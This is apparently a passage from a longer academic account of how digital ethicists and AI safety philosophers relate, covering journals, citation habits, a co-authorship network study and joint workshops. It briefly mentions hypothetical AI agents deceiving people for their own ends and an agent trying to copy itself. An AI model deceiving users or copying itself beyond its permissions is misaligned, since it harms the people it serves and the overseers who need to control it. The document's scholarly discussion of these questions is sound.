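The safety collection grew out of the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship. Five of the nine lead authors (D'Alessandro, Goldstein, Harding, Sharadin and Thornley) had been fellows, Hendrycks had founded the center, and Kirk-Giannini wrote *What Is AI Safety?* with Harding. Although special issues often grow out of workshops or projects, critics could say that a small circle obtained a respected journal's approval for its own research. But the collection was open to outsiders and to disagreement. Maarten Boudry's paper, written with Simon Friederich, criticises Hendrycks's argument that natural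 selection would make advanced AI systems selfish.

By March 2026 three of the nine, Bales, Kasirzadeh and Levinstein, were working at AI companies. They had gained access in addition to their analytic skill, which suggests that one kind of authority can help a philosopher acquire another.

*Philosophical Studies* had meanwhile published a different collection on AI. Lazar (2024) announced its first eight papers that March in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies*. *Normative Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, the journal's page for the collection, explains that AI designers cannot simply apply the best existing moral theories, because AI systems have different abilities and limits from people. James Moor made much the same point about computers in 1985.

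Pamela Robinson, one of this collection's editors, also co-wrote *Shutdown-Seeking AI* with Goldstein for the safety collection. Her work and Lazar's link the two collections. The contrast between Floridi's issues and the safety collection is therefore sharper than the contrast within a single journal.

Philosophers have also started their own journal on the subject, *Philosophy of AI*. Löhr, in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*, writes that it is the only fully open-access journal in the analytic philosophy of AI and that authors pay nothing to publish in it. Its first volume opens with an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and their co-author. A new journal can give a field a place to publish that neither older group controls, but hiring committees may take years to decide how much to value its articles.

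Floridi ends his introduction by telling philosophers to leave their ivory tower and work with technologists, policymakers and the public. In a press interview, he praised philosophy that does not "navel-gaze". Bostrom had much the same complaint about Oxford. They disagree about superintelligence, but both think academic philosophy has been too slow to take up the most important changes in technology. Both have spent much of their careers in institutes that mix philosophers with other specialists.

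### Who reads and cites whom

Digital ethicists complain that AI safety philosophers overlook decades of work on technology. The Center for AI Safety's call for philosophers gives the complaint some support, since none of the forerunners it listed became known through computer ethics. A philosopher could have begun the fellowship without learning that the field existed, and might first have heard of it in Wendell Wallach's talk.

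The first pages of *What Is AI Safety?* follow a similar pattern. To illustrate theoretical work on alignment, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. For technical work, they cite machine learning papers. These are natural choices in a description of AI safety. They don't suggest that Harding and Kirk-Giannini overlook ethicists, since their main proposal is to count the ethicists' research on harms as safety research.

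If missing citations are evidence of neglect, Floridi's introduction is no better, because its only references are two of his own books. The same standard has to apply even though a seven-page introduction need not survey a field and Floridi explains that he will not summarise the articles or look for common themes.

A fair count of how often AI safety papers cite digital ethics would include only papers on topics the two fields share. Suppose 30 of 100 safety papers address questions that digital ethicists had already studied, such as who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm, and 12 of those 30 cite the earlier work. If none of the other 70 cite any digital ethics, a critic could report that 88% of safety papers don't cite it. The fair figure is 60%, because 18 of the 30 relevant papers left it out. A paper on whether rational agents would resist being switched off may have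 had nothing in digital ethics to cite.

Manipulation would be a good topic for such a count. In "Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI", another paper for *Philosophical Studies*, Christian Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people normally have to meet. He is concerned about both political misinformation and future AI agents that might deceive people for their own purposes. Floridi's idea of hypersuasion addresses many of the same concerns. A writer on either side who ignored the other's work might propose a standard that others had already found inadequate.

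Safety philosophers reply that the specialist journals passed over alignment first, but this is wrong as a general claim. In 2012, *Minds and Machines*, one of the oldest journals in the field, published Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", which introduced the orthogonality thesis under that name. That year it also published a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on how to control an AI system that only answers questions. Iason Gabriel's article on alignment appeared there in 2020.

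More recent examples come from other specialist journals. Kirk-Giannini's "Is Alignment Unsafe?" came out in 2024 in *Philosophy & Technology*, the journal most closely associated with Floridi, though it is only four pages long. Leonard Dung published a paper in *AI and Ethics* that year on ways to reduce catastrophic risks, according to the publication list of PAIR, a research centre for philosophy and AI in Erlangen. He published another, on what it takes for an artificial system to be an agent, in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, a general philosophy journal.

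A handful of articles does not show that editors treated the subject fairly, because editors may have rejected many more, and journals do not list the papers they reject. A safety philosopher with ten rejections from specialist journals would have a legitimate grievance even if Bostrom's paper was accepted. Only the journals' submission records could show whether papers on alignment did worse than others of similar quality.

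Career incentives explain much of the distance between digital ethicists and AI safety philosophers, even without hostility. A young analytic philosopher who wants a permanent post gains more from an article in *Philosophical Studies* than from one in *Ethics and Information Technology*, because most members of a hiring committee know the first journal and may never have read the second. She then cites work her referees are likely to know. Digital ethicists have their own reasons for staying with journals whose referees understand data protection law or hospital software. People at the Future of Humanity Institute, who felt little need to publish in journals, put some of their ideas in reports and online, where neither set of referees would have seen them.

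### Existential risk in the reference works

The two main reference works on digital ethics both cover existential risk, which makes it harder to defend a clean division between digital ethicists and AI safety philosophers. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher best known for her work on privacy, edited the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, which contains Vold and Harris's chapter on how AI might threaten humanity's existence. It is only one chapter in a large book, so the subject is not central to the handbook.

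The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the ethics of AI and robotics lists superintelligence and existential risk among its ten main debates, alongside topics such as privacy, manipulation and bias. It explains the argument that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, the main objections, and what it would take to control a superintelligent system. It says philosophers who reject the argument should admit they may be wrong, so the discussion can be worth having even if the danger is very unlikely.

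The entry is partly critical of safety philosophy. It suggests that superintelligence may seem more central to people in affluent and peaceful societies, while racial discrimination or economic injustice is more prominent elsewhere. It finds religious undertones in some of the discussion, such as the hope of immortality through uploading minds to computers. It calls technical AI safety an important task closely related to AI ethics, but objects to discussing AI ethics entirely in terms of risk. Some harms have already happened, so they are no longer risks, and some moral objections do not depend on consequences. For example, a city that watches its residents through their phones may wrong them even if no harm follows.

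These passages weaken the view that digital ethicists refuse to discuss existential risk, but the encyclopedia is a less independent source than it appears. Vincent Müller wrote the entry, and Sandberg calls him a key member of the Future of Humanity Institute's team and credits him with much of the success of its AI conferences. The institute held a conference on the effects of artificial general intelligence in December 2012, which may well be the one Müller means when he dates the first conference on AI ethics to 2012. Another of its conferences, in 2013, brought together philosophers and computer scientists, including Stuart Russell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

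Müller is therefore a better example than his encyclopedia entry, because he is hard to classify as either a digital ethicist or an AI safety philosopher. He worked at Bostrom's institute, later published an objection to Bostrom's central argument, and wrote the standard survey of the field, which puts privacy and bias well before superintelligence.

Newer reference works also mix the two groups. A 2026 collection of debates edited by Kasirzadeh, Sven Nyholm and John Zerilli includes Häggström's essay on the two fields and a chapter by Floridi. From the safety side, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI safety as an interdisciplinary field concerned with harms from AI. They identify areas where philosophers can contribute most, such as giving systems ethical principles, supervising systems more capable than their designers, and making models easier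 to understand. Digital ethicists have written about the first and last of these for years. On the last, they usually want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant could use, while safety researchers want to know what is happening inside the model.

### Opinion and appointments

The encyclopedias' coverage may not reflect what most philosophers believe. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey of nearly 1,800 philosophers included a question about whether future AI systems could be conscious, but none about how dangerous they might be. Someone who thinks machines can't be conscious could still fear them, so the answers don't show what philosophers think about the risk.

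An older survey by Müller and Bostrom, which the Future of Humanity Institute lists among its key papers, comes closer. They questioned four groups of experts, including people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and published the results in 2016. Across all four groups, respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. But people who go to such a conference are already interested in AI, and not all of them are philosophers. The answers also date from long before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what philosophers in a typical department think now.

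Appointments would show which kinds of expertise departments will pay for, but job titles are a poor way to count them. An advertisement for a lecturer in the ethics of AI could attract both a specialist in welfare software and a decision theorist who works on shutdown, and other posts do not mention AI at all. Rutgers University hired Kirk-Giannini in 2019. It lists his interests as ranging from the philosophy of language and religion to formal epistemology, along with the work on technology he had begun in graduate school. He held his fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023. A count of only the posts with AI in the title could miss him, although he is an editor of the safety collection.

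## How much the two groups work together

Co-authorship is easier to count than appointments, because every paper lists its authors. The main count so far is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which the computer scientists Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon and Beck Miller of Emory published in December 2025. They studied co-authorship at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and concluded that safety and ethics researchers form two separate communities joined by a few people.

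### Sorting the papers

Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language technology, and three, including FAccT, specialise in safety, security or ethics. Together they published 102,329 papers. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". If a paper's title or abstract contained at least one keyword, they used a language model to classify whether the paper was mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

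Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They classed papers scoring 1 as pure safety, those scoring 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones, or 9.5%. They scored authors the same way, using all their papers, then dropped everyone who had written only one, which left 4,564 people for the network of authors.

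### Homophily in a network of six people

Homophily is the share of links that join people of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo work mainly on safety, and Dev, Eva and Finn mainly on ethics. A link means that two people have written a paper together, and there are six:

- Ana and Ben, Ana and Cleo, Ben and Cleo (both in safety)
- Dev and Eva, Eva and Finn (both in ethics)
- Cleo and Dev (one from each)

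Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Three of the four links involving a safety researcher are within safety (75%), and two of the three involving an ethics researcher are within ethics (67%). The overall figure is higher than both because it counts the link between Cleo and Dev only once, while the group figures count it twice, once for each group.

The figures for the real network are almost the same, at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If two equal-sized groups chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half the links would be within a group.

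However, some of this homophily results from how authors are labelled. A person with only pure safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with a person who has only pure ethics papers, because the joint paper would count towards both their scores. In the example, Cleo and Dev's paper would make at least one of them a mixed author. The links between the groups must therefore involve mixed authors. The three percentages are also consistent with a network of just two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to one of the groups, but they do not explain how.

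Of the 4,564 authors, 51% count as mixed, 27% as pure safety and 22% as pure ethics. Since so few papers are mixed, many of the mixed authors have probably written safety papers and ethics papers separately. For example, a researcher could publish on deceptive models one year and on biased ones the next without a co-author from the other group.

The keywords are also a rough guide to what a paper is about. "Explainability" and "validation" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "misinformation" are on the ethics list. A paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could therefore count as safety research, and a fairness paper that mentions validation data could count as mixed. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the false positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They added the language model to remove irrelevant papers,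 and its decisions closely matched those of two human annotators, but they still used the keywords to assign papers to a side.

There is also no comparison with other neighbouring fields. People who study machine translation may write just as rarely with people who study speech recognition, so rare co-authorship alone does not show a schism.

### Steps and bridges between authors

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship links, or steps, separate two people. In the six-person network, Ana is four steps from Finn, through Cleo, Dev and Eva. The table shows the share of pairs in the real network that are connected within a given number of steps.

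| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

To find out what chance alone would produce, they kept every link but repeatedly reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In these shuffled networks, 21.5% of cross-group pairs were within five steps of each other, so the real figure of 16.9% is about a fifth lower. However, the table makes the separation look less severe. Within five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group is no longer statistically significant.

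The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. In the shuffled networks, where the labels mean nothing, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of these paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a common feature of co-authorship networks, in which a few prolific people connect everybody else. Roytburg and Miller instead take it as a sign that contact between the groups depends on a tiny elite.

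They then removed the best-connected authors to test how much contact between the groups depended on them. Removing 100 reduced the share of paths through the top 1% to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks. The change in homophily is more informative. It rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without those 100 authors, and to 90.7% without the top 400. Well-connected authors evidently collaborate across the groups more than others do, so cooperation would decline if several of them changed subject.

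It is unclear how far any of this applies to philosophers. None of the twelve conferences is a philosophy conference, and Roytburg and Miller left out all journals. Philosophers also often write alone, and a paper with one author creates no links. A philosopher who answers the other side in such a paper would not appear in the network, however thoroughly they had read its work. A fair count would have to start with journals, such as those that published the collections on AI ethics and AI safety.

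### Agreement among writers on general intelligence

A discourse study in the journal *AI & Society* found much more agreement, though it compared different groups, technical writers on the ethics of artificial general intelligence and writers from philosophy and neighbouring disciplines. Both treated existential risk as the central problem and thought people have extensive duties to future generations. But the technical writers wanted more authority for technical experts, while the philosophical writers wanted more public participation and doubted that anyone could be an expert on a machine that did not yet exist.

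The method of choosing the texts explains much of the agreement. In May 2019, the study's author searched an engineering database and PhilPapers, a philosophy database, for works that combined ethics with terms such as "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". The final sample had 81 articles and books: 38 from the engineering database, 39 from PhilPapers and four from both. Writers who use those terms usually already think the subject deserves attention. The search would not have found an article on racial bias in sentencing software, so the sample left out most digital ethicists and any disagreement they might have expressed.

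The study's two groups also reflect which database a paper came from more than its writers' training. For example, the study quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the philosophical side and a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, published in *Minds and Machines*, on the technical side. Still, people from both backgrounds in this sample who wrote about general intelligence mostly feared the same thing, which counts against the idea that philosophers and engineers are bound to clash over AI.

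### Shared problems and clearer labels

Some researchers proposed cooperation before the open letters of 2023. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two sets of concerns are connected and that researchers should look for problems they share. For example, a method for finding out why a system refused a loan might later help people check a far more capable system.

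Roytburg and Miller suggest some newer ways for the two groups to help each other. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help ethicists audit it for bias. Ethicists know how to involve the people a system affects in its design, which could help safety researchers decide whose values the system should follow. Roytburg and Miller also want shared benchmarks that require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. A developer could not pass such a benchmark by blocking every request in a dialect that the safety filter handles badly.

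This approach works where the problems overlap. It offers less to philosophers whose questions have no counterpart in the other field.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the problem. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they pointed out that the labels conflate four things that can vary separately: how advanced the technology is, when its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be.

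| Case | Technology | Timing of effects | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects qualified older applicants | Existing | Now | Documented | Limited |
| Training AI models adds to carbon emissions | Existing | Now and for generations | Well understood | Limited, if AI is the only source counted |
| A government uses automated surveillance to stay in power for ever | Existing or close to it | For generations | Speculative | Extreme |
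| A superintelligent system takes control | Far more advanced | Unknown | Speculative | Extreme |

The third case is "near-term" in its technology and "long-term" in its effects. Two people who argue about whether it deserves funding may find that they agree about how bad it would be and disagree only about how likely it is. They could then look for evidence about its likelihood.

Häggström would drop the labels "short-term" and "long-term" because many experts think the decisive advances in AI could come within a few years, which makes "long-term" confusing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to "short-term". Bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, they argue, and people who hear their concerns called "short-term" may feel they are being called short-sighted.

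### Agreement on policies and on what the dispute is about

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision without trying to agree on the reasons for it. For example, if a bill required AI companies to report serious accidents, a digital ethicist and a safety philosopher might both sign a letter to parliament supporting it. The ethicist might sign because victims need to know who harmed them, and the safety philosopher because small accidents give warning of larger ones.

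Such an agreement is likely to weaken when somebody has to write the details, because each group's reasons for supporting the bill then matter again. If the bill defines a serious accident by the number of deaths, it leaves out a benefits system that wrongly cuts off thousands of families. If it covers every unfair decision, the agency may get too many reports to notice one about an AI agent that tried to copy itself.

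Bristow and colleagues list policies that broad coalitions have backed in open letters, including restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes and legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. Protection for testers is a particularly good candidate for cooperation, since auditors looking for racial bias and those looking for dangerous capabilities both need access to a model without the threat of a lawsuit.

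Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher tried to improve the argument between the two groups. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), they recommended evaluating particular risks separately from the politics of risk. For example, a chief executive might warn of extinction while lobbying against a law on training data. Proving that he gains a great deal from the warning doesn't show how likely extinction is. His proposals may also be bad even if a safety philosopher shows that the danger is real. Sætra and Danaher feared that if people kept confusing the evaluation of risks with the politics, nobody would manage short-term or long-term risks properly.

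According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethicists would be more willing to cooperate if safety researchers acknowledged that technology companies benefit from talk of existential risk, whether or not the risk is real. Safety philosophers could concede this without giving up any of their arguments.

### The "false binary"

Bristow and Thorburn first published their essay in 2023, and Acosta-Navas, a philosopher at Loyola University Chicago, joined them for a longer version a year later. They call the two camps Ethics and Alignment, describe them as stereotypes, and argue that real people fit them badly. Opinions about AI vary on many questions, such as whether open-source models are dangerous or whether recent progress is a real change. Someone can think powerful AI is close and still care most about workers' rights. Some groups, including people who want to speed up AI development, belong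 to neither camp.

They accept that the camps have real differences. The most basic, in their view, is over how likely AI is to escape human control. The camps also differ in their values, since Alignment tends to aim at protecting the greatest number of people, including future ones, while Ethics gives priority to those who are already worst off. They also notice an odd contrast in how much each camp expects of developers. Ethics holds developers responsible for very hard social problems, while Alignment doubts that they can solve even the technical problems in front of them.

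They use John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception to separate good ideas from objectionable ones. People can share the concept of justice but have different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, a critic could accept the concept of AI safety but reject longtermists' conception of it, in which artificial general intelligence has a special place in human history.

Their practical advice includes assigning different concerns to different teams within an institution, testing disputed claims where possible, and setting up democratic oversight of AI. They also encourage people to be "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right or their own side is wrong. If a well-known fairness researcher says that recent advances in AI are more than hype, other fairness researchers may listen, because she has no obvious reason to say it. Safety researchers who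 criticise colleagues for dismissing present harms can have the same effect.

The essay claims that people who oppose building bridges between the two groups are a minority, but it offers no measurements, and nobody has counted them. The large share of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network gives this claim some support, since it suggests that many researchers do not stay in one camp. But Bristow and colleagues considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and did not name the people who had commented on drafts.

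### The Stanford workshop

The best-documented attempt to work together was the workshop on sociotechnical AI safety that Lazar helped organise at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023, a few months after his article with Nelson. According to Stanford HAI, one of the hosts, the workshop aimed to bring together leading practitioners of the sociotechnical approach and help spread it in research and practice. Most of those who came were probably already willing to cooperate, so the workshop is a poor test of whether the fiercest opponents could.

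Speakers had an assigned discussant from another institution. Stanford HAI's *November 16 Agenda* begins with Shazeda Ahmed's talk on the epistemic community of AI safety, with Alan Chan of Mila, a Canadian AI institute, as discussant. In her research, Ahmed criticizes how closed that community can be. Yet according to Stanford HAI, she said in the discussion that fairness researchers could use the AI safety community's methods of community-building as a model.

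One talk turned a standard argument in AI safety into an argument for including more people. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had shown mathematically that, under certain assumptions, a system that optimises only some of the things its user cares about will keep taking resources from the rest until the result is as bad as it can be for the user. Suppose a housing office has 12 staff hours a day and spends four each on phone calls, online forms and home visits. A scheduling system that gets credit only for calls and forms will move hours away from home visits until calls and forms get six each and visits get none.

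Hadfield-Menell then asked what follows if different people depend on each service. The tenants who need home visits had four hours before the system arrived and now have none. By the same mathematics, a group left out of a system's goals can end up worse off than if nobody had built the system. Participants objected that the proof treats the services as independent. If home visits prevented many phone calls, the scheduler might keep some. The argument is still a good example of cooperation, because it gives safety researchers a reason in their own terms for something ethicists have long demanded.

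Two other talks described attempts to let the public influence how a chatbot behaves. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind ran focus groups with people from four groups marginalised in the United States, including African Americans and women. The participants discussed a model's answers, and the researchers turned the discussions into rules. These rules differed in important ways from those developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered.

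Anthropic, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and propose their own. The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and one on the company's. The two models performed equally well, and the public's version showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

These projects made more progress than most because they gave both sides the same practical task. An engineer needs rules to train a model on, and an ethicist wants to know who wrote them, so they could work together without giving up their own subjects or agreeing about the future, including the probability of extinction. The researchers could also compare the results.

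Participants stopped agreeing when the discussion turned to power. They asked whether a private company should run a democratic process, especially when its own researchers wrote up the rules. They worried that accepting only principles with broad support would favour majorities. Many also thought that adjusting a finished model came too late to correct what it had learned earlier. AI safety work also lacked community advocacy groups, and the workshop's speakers came from universities, research institutes and AI companies.

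Lazar and other participants were planning further events, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. MINT Lab's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?* describes a 2024 session on the subject at FAccT, the fairness researchers' own conference. Andrew Smart and colleagues ran the session, which drew on both safety engineering and studies of labour.

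### A joint research agenda

A similar meeting at Berkeley in 2023 had more concrete results. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, sets out fifteen proposals that grew mostly out of conversations there. Its fourteen authors include Cameron Kirk-Giannini, David Krueger, Luke Thorburn and Nathan Lambert. Lambert had a speaking role at Stanford, and Stanford HAI's *November 17 Agenda* lists another of the fourteen, Julian Michael of New York University, as a discussant. The same few people attend many of these events, much like the well-connected authors in the co-authorship network.

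Some of the proposals combine the two fields closely. One is to study AI accidents in their social setting. If a hospital's system recommends the wrong dose, investigators would examine the model and also whether nurses had time to check its advice and felt able to overrule it. Others concern legal liability, support for whistleblowers, and a requirement that companies get feedback from many kinds of people before they release a powerful system.

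Curtis and colleagues left out proposals that had little support or that no contributor was available to discuss in depth. They also left out proposals, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured, that did not involve new research. These rules were sensible for a research agenda, but many digital ethicists think changing institutions matters most, so the rules favoured questions that safety researchers would recognise. Curtis and colleagues also describe their aim as extending safety research to include the concerns of ethicists, rather than the other way round.

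### Lazar's laboratory

A laboratory can keep people working together for years, much longer than a two-day workshop. Lazar, who is now also a professor at Johns Hopkins, has one such laboratory, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab. According to the lab, it employs postdocs and students who work on moral and political philosophy, computer science and sociotechnical safety. On its website in 2026, the lab described itself as combining philosophical and computational research and wanting to help design institutions that protect liberal democratic values through the AI transition.

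Its newsletter names three main subjects: whether AI systems can understand and follow moral norms, AI agents, and political philosophy for a world with artificial general intelligence. All three interest both groups. For example, the question of what an agent should do when its user gives a harmful order involves both responsibility, which digital ethicists know well, and alignment, which is about making the agent behave as intended.

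According to MINT Lab's *Seth Lazar*, his projects have had funding from the Australian Research Council, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google, OpenAI and an insurance company. This mix of funders probably makes the laboratory less dependent on any one view of AI, though Google and OpenAI sell the systems it studies. MINT Lab reports that Lazar, Hadfield-Menell and two others received $50,000 to work on a "moral conscience" for AI agents, starting in April 2024, five months after the Stanford workshop. A study of responsible insurance received far more. MINT Lab's figures for it add up to 945,000 Australian dollars from the research council, the insurer and the university. Funders seem more willing to pay for joint work when it concerns a particular industry.

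In early 2026, MINT Lab's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* invited outside philosophers to join the lab's online discussions and use its research tools, including a searchable collection of more than 1,500 papers. It also announced an annual journal that would expect philosophical rigour and technical knowledge of real AI systems.

The same newsletter shows how joint work can stall after a promising start. Lorenzo Manuali, a member of the laboratory, objected, among other things, that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 gave the public no way to contribute, even though Anthropic had already run its experiment with principles from the public. The experiment had shown that such a process was feasible and did not make the model perform worse, but it was still up to Anthropic whether to use it again.

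### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The newest attempt to bring the two groups together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its mission covers safety, ethics and alignment. Roytburg and Miller praise it as a first act of unification, but point out that its call for papers still tends to sort these subjects into separate tracks.

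Tracks make it easier for organisers to find reviewers and arrange rooms, but they also let people attend a joint conference without meeting anyone from the other group. A philosopher who works on shutdown could spend the whole event in the alignment sessions while a specialist in welfare software gave her talk next door. Nobody has yet measured whether attendees go on to work with the other group, and the association has held so few conferences that it has had little time to bring about such work.

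Roytburg and Miller want joint sessions and doctoral workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. These would add links to a co-authorship network, but some of those links might reflect little collaboration, as when a team of engineers invites an ethicist to write the last two paragraphs of a paper.

They also recommend review panels with members from both fields. At present, a paper that combines a test for deception with a study of the people the system might deceive could go to reviewers who understand only half of it. A mixed panel would understand the whole paper but could be harder to please, since the engineer may find the test too simple and the ethicist may find the study too short. Unless the organisers tell reviewers to give credit for the combination, authors would do better to split the work into two papers and send one to each track.
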